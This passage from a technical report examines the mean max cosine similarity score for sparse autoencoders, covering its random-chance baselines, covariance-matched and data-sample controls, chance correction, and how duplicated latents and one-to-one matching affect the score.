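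The planted features and the definition of MMCS were sound, so the main result stands. But the comparison of widths is harder to interpret because, at a fixed α, a wider dictionary also had a weaker penalty. This may explain part of the slow decline in MMCS that Conjecture saw in its widest dictionaries.

### Tracking training with MMCS

In September 2023, Pierre Peigné's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* used the score to test whether a better starting dictionary could shorten training. Cunningham and Riggs had used Peigné's data-generating code in their replication. Peigné planted 256, 512 or 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, used as many latents as features, and measured MMCS during training. Each run ended when the score reached 0.99 or after a fixed number of steps.

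The usual starting point, a set of orthogonal directions, gave an MMCS below 0.30. Using randomly chosen data points as the initial latents raised this to about 0.65 before any training. Each data point is a sum of a few planted features, so it already points partly towards each of them. A sum of two perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and a sum of four such features has a cosine of 0.50 with each (own calculation). A dictionary whose latents are still mixtures of features can therefore score 0.65.

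Dictionaries that started from data points reached 0.95 sooner in two of the three settings, but the orthogonal start always reached scores above 0.95 faster. Peigné suspected that rare features were responsible, because a random sample of data points would mostly contain common ones. A score of 0.99 leaves little room for missing features, since with 512 planted features only about seven can remain at a cosine of 0.30, even if all the others are exact (own calculation).

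Peigné then tried to include rare features in the starting dictionary, for example by grouping similar data points and subtracting the centre of a group from one of its members. With 512 features, the best version reached 0.99 about 10% faster than the orthogonal start. The results varied irregularly with the share of latents initialized this way, and he warned against reading much into them.

### Comparing learned dictionaries with each other

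The 2022 report also proposed a way to use MMCS when the true features are unknown. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same data and computed MMCS with the smaller one in place of the planted features. They reasoned that there are many possible wrong dictionaries and only one right one, so two independently trained dictionaries are most likely to agree if both are right.

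Suppose there are G true features. If the smaller dictionary has G latents and the larger has more, both should contain all the true features. The larger one's extra latents don't matter, because the score averages only over latents in the smaller one. If the smaller dictionary has too few latents, it may combine several features in one latent, which would then lack a close match in the larger one. If it has too many, some will be dead or redundant, and these may lack a match too. The score should therefore be highest when the smaller dictionary has G latents.

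Conjecture reported that this worked on the toy data. But Huben thought the same plot showed the highest score for a dictionary with only half as many latents as there were planted features. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features rather than combining features. A larger dictionary would learn these too, so the two would agree almost perfectly even though the smaller one had missed half of the features. If he is right, high agreement suggests that the smaller dictionary's latents are real features, but not that it has learned all of them.

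On a real language model with 31 million parameters, the dictionaries agreed much less than on the toy data. Sharkey later said he strongly suspected that he and his co-authors hadn't trained the autoencoders for long enough. When Cunningham and Riggs repeated the comparison on a small transformer in June 2023, they looked at the individual MCS values as well as their mean. The values fell into two groups, one of close matches and one near what random directions would give. Larger dictionaries had more close matches, but the second group grew faster, which can lower the mean even as the number of matches rises. For example, if all 100 latents in a dictionary have an MCS of 0.95, the mean is 0.95, but if only 300 of 1,000 latents have that value and the rest have an MCS of 0.30, the mean is about 0.50 (own calculation).

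A latent close to a planted feature is correct, because the planted feature is correct by construction. A high MMCS between two learned dictionaries is weaker evidence, because both may share the same mistake. If both contain a latent halfway between two perpendicular features, these latents have a cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with either feature (own calculation). Comparing dictionaries remained popular because it needs no planted features, and Ghilardi and colleagues did so in 2024 to test their Group-SAEs.

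In their 2023 paper on the Pythia language models, Cunningham and colleagues wanted a dictionary in which every feature of the network has a latent close to it, which is the property that the truth-to-learned score measures. But they had no list of the network's features, and they evaluated their dictionaries without MMCS. They cited the 2022 experiment as evidence that an L1 penalty can recover true features. In their main test of their own latents, one language model described what activated a latent, and another used the description to predict the latent's activations on further text.

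They also varied the penalty and looked for a bend in the curve of reconstruction accuracy against sparsity, which might have indicated a correct dictionary. The curve was smooth, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the network's activity. If so, a real network would have no unique set of features to use as the reference for MMCS.

### Why the score lasted

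Conjecture had expected to look for a better metric, but MMCS was good enough for the experiments that followed. It takes one line to define, works for dictionaries of any width, and is easy to compare between plots. Anyone replicating the 2022 results also needed the same score to check them, and from June 2023 they could start from public code.

Personal connections probably also helped. Sharkey supervised both Peigné's project and the work by Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and colleagues. Bricken commented on the 2022 report before it was published and later led Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*.

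Researchers were still using the score in 2026, though often in modified form. *Sparse Transformer* kept the 2022 formula. Plascencia used a cut-off at a cosine of 0.95, similar to the threshold in the earlier K-SVD test.

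## The score a random dictionary gets

A dictionary of random directions gets an MMCS above zero, because the largest of many random cosines is almost always positive. This chance baseline depends on the number of dimensions d and the width J. It lies between about 0.13 and 0.37 for the experiments described so far, so an MMCS of 0.35 can be due to chance in one experiment and a real but poor result in another.

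### One random cosine

Take a planted feature f and a latent w whose direction is uniformly random. Rotating both together doesn't change their cosine, so f may as well lie along the first axis. To draw w, one can draw d independent standard normal numbers g₁, …, g_d and divide the resulting vector by its length. The cosine is then the first coordinate:

c = g₁ / √(g₁² + … + g_d²)

Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates of w add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of c² is 1/d. This is also the variance, so the standard deviation is 1/√d. A typical random cosine is therefore about ±0.06 in 256 dimensions and ±0.35 in 8.

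The full distribution takes one more step. Since 1 − c² is the share of the squared length that lies outside the first coordinate,

c√(d − 1) / √(1 − c²) = g₁ / √((g₂² + … + g_d²)/(d − 1))

The right-hand side is a standard normal number divided by the root mean square of d − 1 others, which is the definition of Student's t distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. Any statistics library can therefore compute the exact probability that a random cosine exceeds a given value. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, use the equivalent density, proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). This density is highest near −1 and 1 in two dimensions, flat in three, and has a single peak at 0 in higher dimensions. From about five dimensions, the rescaled angles are very close to normally distributed.

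### The best of J draws

A feature's MCS is at most x only if all J cosines are at most x. For independent random latents, the probabilities multiply:

P(MCS ≤ x) = P(c ≤ x)^J

The chance baseline is the mean of this distribution. In three dimensions, the cosine is uniform between −1 and 1, so P(c ≤ x) = (1 + x)/2, and the mean of the largest of J draws is (J − 1)/(J + 1). The worked example with three planted features had four latents in three dimensions, so its chance baseline is 3/5 = 0.60. Its MMCS of 0.80 is only halfway from chance to a perfect score (own calculation).

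In high dimensions there is a rough formula. The cosine is then nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, and the probability that a normal draw lies more than z standard deviations above its mean falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). The largest of J draws lies about where this probability equals 1/J, at z = √(2 ln J), which gives

chance baseline ≈ √(2 ln J / d)

The estimate is somewhat too high at practical sizes because the true tail is thinner than e^(−z²/2). In very low dimensions, the estimate can exceed 1, the maximum possible cosine. The table compares the estimate with the mean of the exact distribution (own calculations).

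| Dimensions (d) | Width (J) | Chance baseline | √(2 ln J / d) | Where these sizes occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.795 | above 1 | illustration |
| 2 | 20 | 0.979 | above 1 | illustration |
| 64 | 256 | 0.346 | 0.416 | Plascencia |
| 64 | 512 | 0.371 | 0.442 | Plascencia |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.347 | 0.402 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.328 | 0.375 | Huben's test, described below |
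| 256 | 512 | 0.189 | 0.221 | Conjecture, one latent per feature |
| 256 | 4,096 | 0.224 | 0.255 | Conjecture, eight latents per feature |
| 256 | 8,192 | 0.235 | 0.265 | *Sparse Transformer* |

The number of planted features G doesn't appear in the formula. Each feature is compared with the same J random latents, so its expected MCS is the same however many other features there are and however they are arranged. G affects only how much the average varies between random dictionaries, and this variation is small enough that one random dictionary is enough to measure the baseline. At d = 256 with 8,192 features and 8,192 latents, the standard deviation is about 0.02 for a single MCS and about 0.0002 for the MMCS (own calculation).

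The formula changes slightly for two variants of the score. The learned-to-truth score matches each latent to its nearest planted feature, so G replaces J if the planted features are themselves random. With absolute cosines, either a latent or its negative can be close to a feature, so the baseline is nearly that of a dictionary with 2J latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the average absolute cosine between a planted feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15, as the formula predicts for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions (own calculation).

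### Dimension matters more than width

At a width of 512, reducing the number of dimensions from 256 to 64 roughly doubles the baseline, from 0.189 to 0.371. At 256 dimensions, increasing the width eightfold, from 512 to 4,096, raises the baseline only from 0.189 to 0.224. By the rough formula, doubling the baseline through width alone would require raising J to the fourth power, which would take 512 latents to about 70 billion.

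Scores from experiments with different dimensions are therefore hard to compare. The median best cosines in Plascencia's experiments range from 0.47 to 0.73, and the lowest is only about 0.1 above what random latents would get in 64 dimensions. Chance contributes almost nothing to Conjecture's near-perfect scores in 256 dimensions. Even there, widening the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents raises the random score by about 0.035, which matters if the scores are low and the differences between widths are small.

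In high dimensions, no realistic number of random latents can match the MMCS of good recovery. A random dictionary needs about 1,500 latents to reach an MMCS of 0.9 at d = 8, about 10¹² at d = 32 and about 2 × 10⁹³ at d = 256 (own calculations). Each additional dimension multiplies the number needed to reach an MMCS of c by about 1/√(1 − c²), or 2.3 at c = 0.9.

Cai and colleagues prove the general version of this for the closest pair among n random points. If ln n grows more slowly than the dimension, even the closest pair becomes perpendicular in the limit. If ln n grows faster, the smallest angle shrinks to zero, and if it grows in proportion, the smallest angle approaches a value in between. In their example, a cosine as large as 0.615 can arise by chance among only 50 points in 30 dimensions.

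With 8,192 features and 8,192 random latents in 256 dimensions, the highest score any single feature gets by chance is typically about 0.34. This is the largest of 67 million cosines, and the probability that any of them exceeds 0.4 is less than one in a thousand (own calculation). An individual MCS of 0.5 is therefore too high to be explained by isotropic chance, even if the dictionary's average is close to that of a random one.

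Korznikov and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the language model Gemma 2, at 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents. They trained autoencoders in which each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Under this constraint, the probability that any latent could match an arbitrary feature's direction is below 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶. These autoencoders still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted ones.

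### Learned latents that score like random ones

Cunningham and Riggs compared dictionaries from a small transformer and found a group of MCS values near chance level that peaked between about 0.25 and 0.4. The layer had 128 neurons. In a layer of that size, 98% of random MCS values against 8,192 latents fall between 0.28 and 0.40 (own calculation from the exact distribution).

Robert Huben tested the resemblance with the same autoencoders. He computed the MCS of each of 1,024 latents in one dictionary against another dictionary of 8,192, and kept only the values below 0.5. For comparison, he did the same with two dictionaries of the same sizes filled with standard normal numbers. Random values practically never reach 0.5 at this size, so the cut removed only the close matches among the learned values. The histograms of the remaining learned and random values looked nearly identical.

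Huben then measured the difference between the histograms with the earthmover distance, which is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one histogram into the other. He generated four random sets. They were generally closer to each other than to the learned values, but the distances were within a factor of two. In one case, the learned values were closer to a random set than that set was to another random one.

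To check that the measure could detect a real difference, Huben made another random set in which the larger dictionary had twice as many latents (16,384). This set was much further from all the others, even though the doubling raises the average MCS by only about 0.014 (own calculation). So the unmatched latents were close to chance on a fairly sensitive test. The results were similar when the smaller dictionary had 2,048 or 4,096 latents, and somewhat further from chance when it had 512.

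Only seven of the 256 latents in the smallest dictionary had an MCS below 0.5, but fewer than a quarter of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a close match. Much of the larger dictionary's average is therefore the chance baseline.

Huben's test shows that these latents are unrelated to the other dictionary, but they may still be meaningful. He suggested that they might be dead, respond to noise, or represent real features that the larger dictionary had missed, but he had no evidence to choose between these explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* later found the same two groups, which it calls "shared" and "orphan" latents. Some orphans had explanations that scored well, so those latents were probably meaningful. Planted data remove this ambiguity for the truth-to-learned score, because the autoencoder has missed any planted feature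 whose MCS is at chance level.

Chance can also make the average maximum cosine fall as models get larger. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained autoencoders on all layers of a language model at once and measured each decoder vector's largest cosine with any other in the same dictionary. The average was lower for larger language models. With 64 latents per dimension, as in these dictionaries, the isotropic baseline also falls, from about 0.18 at 512 dimensions to 0.10 at 2,048 (own calculation), so some of the decrease would occur even if the decoder vectors were random.

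The paper did include a random control for the cosines of all pairs of latents. The distribution for the learned latents was shifted slightly to the right of that for an equal number of normally distributed random vectors, and had a somewhat heavier tail. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise compares published SAE decoders with controls of the same shape, after scaling all columns to length 1. It notes that some geometric quantities average d divided by the width in any dictionary, so their absolute values depend on the shape of the matrix rather than on what the autoencoder learned.

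### Controls that know something about the data

Uniformly random directions are isotropic, meaning they are spread evenly over the space. Real and synthetic data are often concentrated in some part of it, and an autoencoder can learn this without finding any features. A control that ignores this concentration may be too easy to beat.

Suppose every planted feature has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction and is otherwise random. An isotropic random dictionary of 8,192 latents in 256 dimensions still scores 0.235. If the latents also have a cosine of 0.5 with the common direction and are otherwise random, the shared component adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to every cosine between a latent and a feature, and the rest adds 0.75 times the cosine between two random directions. The baseline rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.235 = 0.43 (own calculation).

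Confining the features to fewer dimensions has a similar effect. If all planted features lie in a 32-dimensional subspace of the 256-dimensional space, random latents from that subspace score 0.61, the same as at d = 32 (own calculation). In such a test, an MMCS of 0.6 would show that the autoencoder had found the subspace, but not that it had recovered any individual feature.

Cai and colleagues use the same effect to test whether data are isotropic, by checking whether the closest pair is too close to be explained by chance. In five-dimensional simulations, the test rejected isotropy in 99% of samples when the coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, and in 91% when all coordinates were positive. It rejected only 18% when the correlation was 0.5, so moderate structure can be present without producing unusually close pairs.

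A covariance-matched control allows for such structure. The experimenter estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the data, draws J vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, scales each to length 1, and scores them as a dictionary. The typical cosine between two such vectors is about √(tr(Σ²))/tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals 1/√d when all directions have the same variance. If 10 of 256 dimensions share half the variance evenly and the other 246 share the rest evenly, the typical cosine is about the same as for isotropic data in 38 dimensions (own calculation).

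Korznikov and colleagues measured how much this affects reconstruction. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 with the decoder frozen at random directions, training only the other weights. Isotropic directions explained 43% of the variance and covariance-matched directions 57%, while a fully trained autoencoder explained 85%. Matching the covariance closed a third of the gap between isotropic directions and full training without learning any decoder directions.

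The covariance-matched version did not always do better. In one setting on the language model Llama 3, it explained none of the variance. With the encoder frozen instead of the decoder, matching the covariance usually made the results worse. The paper recommends using whichever version is stronger for each component. The same policy makes sense for MMCS, although these experiments measured reconstruction, not the recovery of known directions.

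A Gaussian sample is still symmetric around zero, whereas planted data with non-negative coefficients are not. A stronger control uses J randomly chosen data points, scaled to length 1, as the latents. If k features are active in a data point with equal strength and are nearly perpendicular, the data point has a cosine of about 1/√k with each of them. With eight active features, this is 0.35. Unequal strengths raise the cosine for the strongest feature, to 0.75 if it is three times as strong as each of the seven others (own calculations).

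Peigné scored his two starting dictionaries before training, so they were in effect controls of both kinds. The isotropic baseline for his sizes is 0.25 to 0.28 (own calculation). The dictionary of orthogonal directions scored close to this baseline, and the dictionary of data points scored about 0.65, more than twice as high.

### Transcoders and autoencoders on known neurons

The choice of control greatly affects a result from October 2026. *Sparse Transformer* trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. In each of its 8,192-neuron layers, only the eight most strongly activated neurons may be active at a time. Each such layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known 256-dimensional value vectors with non-negative weights, which is the form an autoencoder assumes.

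The experiment compared two ways of recovering the middle layer's value vectors. A sparse autoencoder received the layer's output and had to reproduce it. A transcoder with the same architecture received the layer's input and had to predict the output. Both had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time, so either could in principle represent the true vectors exactly.

The transcoder's MMCS was 0.709 and the autoencoder's was 0.465, a difference the paper reports as 52.6%. The transcoder also had the lower reconstruction error after normalisation, 0.010 against 0.038, even though its input did not include the output it had to predict. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder can reconstruct the output with directions that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to the computation, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does across its inputs.

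*Sparse Transformer* gives chance levels for several of its other measurements, such as random guessing for the interpretability test and removing random neurons for its circuits, but not for MMCS. The isotropic baseline at these sizes is 0.235, so the transcoder scores 0.474 above chance and the autoencoder 0.230. Measured from that baseline, the transcoder's score is 106% higher than the autoencoder's, which is twice the published improvement (own calculation).

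The paper repeated the comparison with other sparsity levels and designs, using three random seeds for each. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

| Setting | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Ratio of scores | Ratio after subtracting 0.235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
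| BatchTopK | 0.411 | 0.701 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Matryoshka | 0.365 | 0.559 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The transcoder scores higher than the autoencoder in every row, and the scores varied by at most 0.0002 between seeds, so neither noise nor subtracting the baseline changes the ranking. The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on whether the baseline is subtracted. The ratio of the transcoder's score to the autoencoder's is the same for Matryoshka as for the main setting before the subtraction, but clearly larger after it, because the Matryoshka autoencoder scores closer to the baseline.

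The true floor is probably higher than 0.235. In a separate analysis, the paper compared the weight vectors of a smaller, densely active layer with weighted averages of the sparse layer's vectors. After shuffling, the cosine was still about 0.15. The cosine would average zero for unrelated isotropic vectors, so these vectors seem to share a common direction.

A sample of the layer's outputs would be a much harder control. If all neurons were active equally often and equally strongly, each value vector would appear in about eight of 8,192 randomly chosen outputs, with a typical cosine of 0.35. Chance overlaps with the other active vectors would raise the highest of these cosines to about 0.43 (own estimate, assuming isotropic value vectors). Unequal strengths would raise this number further, while rarely active neurons would lower it because they might appear in none of the sampled outputs.

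If the data-sample score is near 0.43, the autoencoder's 0.465 is hardly better than raw outputs of the layer, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders are worse. The transcoder would still be far ahead, with a relative advantage of about 700%. Relative advantage is a poor summary because it can be 53%, 106% or 700% depending on the control. The difference between the transcoder's and autoencoder's scores is 0.244 under all three controls, because the common baseline cancels out. Measuring the data-sample score would require no training, only a forward pass over some text and one matrix product.

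### Correcting the score for chance

A simple correction puts chance at 0 and perfect recovery at 1:

corrected score = (MMCS − chance) / (1 − chance)

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form. With the isotropic baseline of 0.235, the transcoder's score of 0.709 becomes 0.62 and the autoencoder's 0.465 becomes 0.30. A dictionary that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

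If an autoencoder finds a share p of the planted features exactly and the rest are at chance level, its MMCS is p + (1 − p) × chance, and its corrected score is p. For example, the dictionary of 4,096 exact latents for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 features has an MMCS of about 0.36. The chance level at this size is 0.13, so the corrected score is 0.26, close to the quarter of the features that the dictionary contains (own calculation).

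The correction also makes published scores easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark and reported MMCS values from 0.309, for a Matryoshka autoencoder with 20 active latents, to 0.825, for a TopK autoencoder with 100. They gave no chance value, but the isotropic baseline with about 16,000 directions to choose from is 0.14. The corrected scores therefore run from about 0.20 to 0.80 (own calculation), all well above isotropic chance.

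The corrected score can be read as the share of features recovered only if each feature is either found exactly or missed completely. The autoencoder's score of 0.30 on the sparse transformer could mean that it found 30% of the value vectors exactly and missed the rest, or that every value vector had a best cosine of 0.465. Subtracting a constant from the average cannot distinguish these cases.

The correction also does not remove the ceiling on the score of a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features. In the example above, the corrected score was only 0.26 even though every latent was correct. The corrected score becomes unstable when the chance baseline is close to 1. For 20 latents in two dimensions, the baseline is 0.979, so raising the MMCS from 0.97 to 0.99 moves the corrected score from about −0.4 to 0.5 (own calculation). A high MMCS in a toy model with two or three dimensions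 is weak evidence of recovery, with or without the correction.

The corrected score depends most on which control supplies the chance value. Replacing the baseline of 0.235 with the estimated data-sample baseline of 0.43 lowers the corrected scores on the sparse transformer from 0.62 to 0.49 for the transcoder and from 0.30 to 0.06 for the autoencoder. A corrected score published without its baseline is therefore harder to interpret than the raw one. If a paper reports the raw MMCS and the score of a named control, readers can redo the correction with a different control.

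## Duplicated latents

A dictionary can contain several latents for the same planted feature. MMCS averaged over true features counts only the closest of these copies, while the reverse average, taken over latents, counts each copy as a good match.

### Ten features and twenty latents

Suppose ten planted features are all at right angles to one another, and an autoencoder has twenty latents. If all twenty latents are exact copies of one feature, that feature has an MCS of 1 and the other nine have an MCS of 0, so the truth-to-learned score is 0.10. The learned-to-truth score is 1.00, because every latent matches a planted feature exactly. If the autoencoder instead learns two exact copies of each feature, both scores are 1.00 (own calculations, as are all later figures from this example).

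Reporting the score in both directions therefore reveals a dictionary that copies one feature twenty times, but not one that copies every feature twice. A dictionary that copies every feature twice scores 1.00 in both directions, as does one with exactly one latent per feature, so no combination of the two scores can distinguish them.

Copies can also raise the learned-to-truth score of an imperfect dictionary. Suppose five of ten latents match planted features exactly and the other five have an MCS of 0.40, for an average of 0.70. Adding ten copies of one exact latent raises the average to 0.85, although the dictionary recovers no additional features.

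Copies do little harm if the only aim is to find the planted directions. They matter more if someone wants to use a latent as a detector, because one copy may be active on some of the inputs that contain the feature and the other copy on the rest. In a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features, each extra copy also uses up a latent that could have represented another feature.

### Copies that differ slightly

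An exact copy leaves the truth-to-learned score unchanged, but an inexact one can raise it by giving the maximum another draw.

Duplicate latents raise MCS only slightly in high dimensions. Suppose each copy is the planted feature plus an independent random error, equally large on average in every dimension, and the copies have an average cosine of 0.90 with the feature. In 256 dimensions, the standard deviation of these cosines is only about 0.009. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so eight copies raise the expected MCS from 0.90 to about 0.913. Two copies add about 0.005 and 64 copies about 0.02 (own calculations).

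Random errors in 256 dimensions have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to the feature, so every copy is at almost the same angle to it. In eight dimensions the errors vary more, and eight copies add about 0.06 to the score (own calculation). Copies that an autoencoder learns from the same data probably also share part of their error, which would make the gain smaller.

Taking the maximum discards most of the information in such copies. Averaging the eight latents would cancel much of their independent error and give a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.986 to the planted feature (own calculation).

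### Why training can leave copies

Copies are most likely when the dictionary has more latents than there are planted features. Once every feature has a latent, the remaining latents have no new feature to represent. They may die, or two latents that start near the same feature may both move towards it and share its activation.

An L1 penalty does not prevent duplicate latents from sharing an activation. If two latents have the same direction w and activations z₁ and z₂, they contribute (z₁ + z₂)w to the reconstruction and λ(z₁ + z₂) to the penalty. Both depend only on the sum, so the loss is the same whether one latent has the whole activation or the two divide it. Other sparsity methods affect duplicates differently (own calculations).

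| Sparsity method | One latent at strength a | Two exact copies at strength a/2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λa | λa |
| Squared penalty | λa² | λa²/2 |
| Penalty on the number of active latents | λ | 2λ |
| TopK | 1 of the k places | 2 of the k places |

A squared penalty favours copies, as *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out for a variant whose penalty reduces to this form. TopK and a penalty on the number of active latents discourage copies that are active together. Neither discourages copies that activate on different inputs, because only one of them is active at a time. TopK also leaves room for copies to be active together if k is larger than the number of features present.

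*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) argues the opposite, that the L1 penalty suppresses a redundant copy because the copy increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. That is true if the copy's activation is added to the original's, but not if the original's activation falls by the same amount.

The penalty does work against inaccurate copies. If a feature has strength 1 and λ is 0.1, the lowest loss for a single latent at cosine c is 1 − (c − 0.05)². This is 0.278 at a cosine of 0.90, 0.116 at 0.99 and 0.098 at 1 (own calculation). Correcting a poor copy, or abandoning it for an accurate one, therefore lowers the loss substantially, but the reduction shrinks to zero as the copy approaches the feature.

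Several inaccurate latents can also reconstruct a feature exactly between them if their errors cancel. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this for the direction in which a network's activity varies most. TopK has no penalty on the size of activations, so one aligned latent and several partly aligned ones achieve the same loss as long as no more than k latents are active. Two latents on opposite sides of a feature, each at a cosine of 0.90 with it, need a total activation of 1.11 to reconstruct it at strength 1 (own calculation). The extra 11% would increase an L1 penalty. In the paper's experiments, adding such a penalty to TopK made autoencoders from different random starts more alike in the parts of their latents outside the main direction. The penalty can therefore pull scattered latents towards a common direction, but it has no further effect once they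 are exact copies.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found many near-duplicate latents despite an L1 penalty. Their method replaces the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best sparse activations for each input. With dictionaries of 12,288 latents for the image model CLIP, the basic version left 9,270 duplicates. Re-estimating the chosen activations without the L1 penalty reduced this to 5,564. Adding a term that penalises similar latents for being active on the same input reduced it to 1. On the language model Pythia-160M, the same term reduced the duplicates from 3,191 to none.

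These counts depend on a generous definition of a duplicate. Choi and colleagues group live latents so that every pair in a group exceeds a cosine threshold, count every latent that shares a group with another, and average the counts over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Two latents with a cosine of 0.6 are 53° apart and may represent related but distinct features. Without planted features, nobody can tell which of the latents counted as duplicates are redundant.

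Some near-copies may be useful. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* considers features that occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction. On data spread around a circle, the loss kept falling as the autoencoder divided the circle among dozens of latents, each active on its own arc. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 (own calculation), although each would cover different inputs. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

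The paper doesn't establish whether this happens in real networks. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling early and the autoencoder did not divide up the shape. In the paper's theoretical model, adding a second latent for a feature with a single direction leaves the loss unchanged. Most planted features have a single direction, so extra latents for them are redundant.

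### The expectation in 2022

In their 2022 report, Conjecture expected an oversized dictionary to contain dead latents, repeated features, or both. They thought the penalty would probably leave only the most accurate copy of each feature active. MMCS, the report's main score, could not test this expectation because, as Conjecture acknowledged, it ignores redundant copies.

For example, the dictionaries with 4,096 latents for 512 features would have had nearly the same MMCS whether the 3,584 surplus latents were all dead or every feature had eight copies.

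Conjecture's count of dead latents offers some support. Dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary was no larger than the planted set, but did appear when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. So some of the surplus latents died, as expected, but the count doesn't show how many of the surviving latents were copies.

### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching is an obvious repair. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it in the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a score from independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources. Despite the name, their version averages absolute cosines:

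MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(fᵢ, wⱼ)| over n one-to-one pairs, where n = min(G, J)

With ten features and twenty latents, matching produces n = 10 pairs. If all twenty latents are copies of one feature, one pair has a cosine of 1 and nine have a cosine of 0, so the MCC is 0.10. Two copies of each feature give ten perfect pairs and an MCC of 1.00. These values equal the truth-to-learned scores, so matching does not solve the problem. It leaves ten latents unscored, and they could be copies or anything else.

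Experiments by Song and colleagues show the effect of leaving latents out. They trained autoencoders with 160 latents on 80 planted features. The MCC with the planted features, which counts only 80 of the latents, was 0.95, but the MCC between autoencoders from different random starts, which counts all 160, was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents can match one feature about equally well, so different runs can end up with different sets.

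Exact copies can produce the same pattern. Suppose two autoencoders have fifteen latents each and both find all ten features, but one duplicates the first five features and the other duplicates the last five. Each has an MCC of 1.00 with the planted features. Their MCC with each other is 0.67, because MCC pairs latents one to one and the five extra latents in each have no identical latent left to pair with. Their MMCS is 1.00 in both directions (own calculation).

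Matching does penalise copies when the dictionary is no wider than the planted set. Suppose there are twenty perpendicular features and ten latents, two copies each of five features. The learned-to-truth score is 1.00, but the MCC is 0.50 because only five latents can have a perfect match. If the ten latents match ten different features, the MCC rises to 1.00. The truth-to-learned score is 0.25 with the copies and 0.50 without them, so both the lost features and the small dictionary lower it (own calculations).

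The score's denominator matters for wide dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares two dictionaries with three measures, each a share of all latents in the first. The one-way rate counts latents whose best match reaches a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. The second measure also requires the two vectors to be each other's nearest neighbours, and the third pairs vectors one to one, starting with the most similar. Suppose a dictionary of twenty latents is compared with ten planted features. The one-way rate is 1.00 whether the dictionary holds twenty copies of one feature or two copies of each. The other two measures give 0.05 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, if ties between exact copies go to one of them.

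Dividing by the number of latents has a drawback too. A dictionary with ten exact latents and ten dead ones that resemble no feature would also get 0.50, so the measure shows that half of the dictionary is surplus, but not whether the surplus latents are copies.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found little difference between one-to-one matching and taking the maximum on a real model, and attributed the small gap to latents whose closest counterpart was already matched to another latent. But neither dictionary was a known ground truth, and if both contain copies of the same feature, one-to-one matching can pair the copies in one with the copies in the other.

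### SynthSAEBench and feature uniqueness

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an MCC and a separate measure of copying in SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Its data are more varied than the 2022 experiment's. For each input, the benchmark draws correlated normal numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's frequency. Unlike Conjecture's method, this makes certain features tend to appear in the same inputs.

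The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one broad feature at the top and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four narrower features directly under it. A narrower feature can be active only if the one directly above it is, and at most one of the four can be active at a time. The strength of the active one rises with that of the feature above it. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

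Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend only 4,096 latents, so their MCC averages over the latents and penalises copies. If a tenth of the latents become exact copies and the rest still match different features exactly, MCC falls from 1.00 to between 0.90 and 0.92, while MMCS falls only from about 0.36 to 0.34 (own calculation). In their experiments, no autoencoder design achieved a perfect MCC. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest despite poor reconstruction, and autoencoders that select their active latents one after another reconstructed best but had poor MCC.

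Their measure of copying, feature uniqueness, finds the closest planted feature for each latent and counts how many different features appear:

uniqueness = number of different closest features / J

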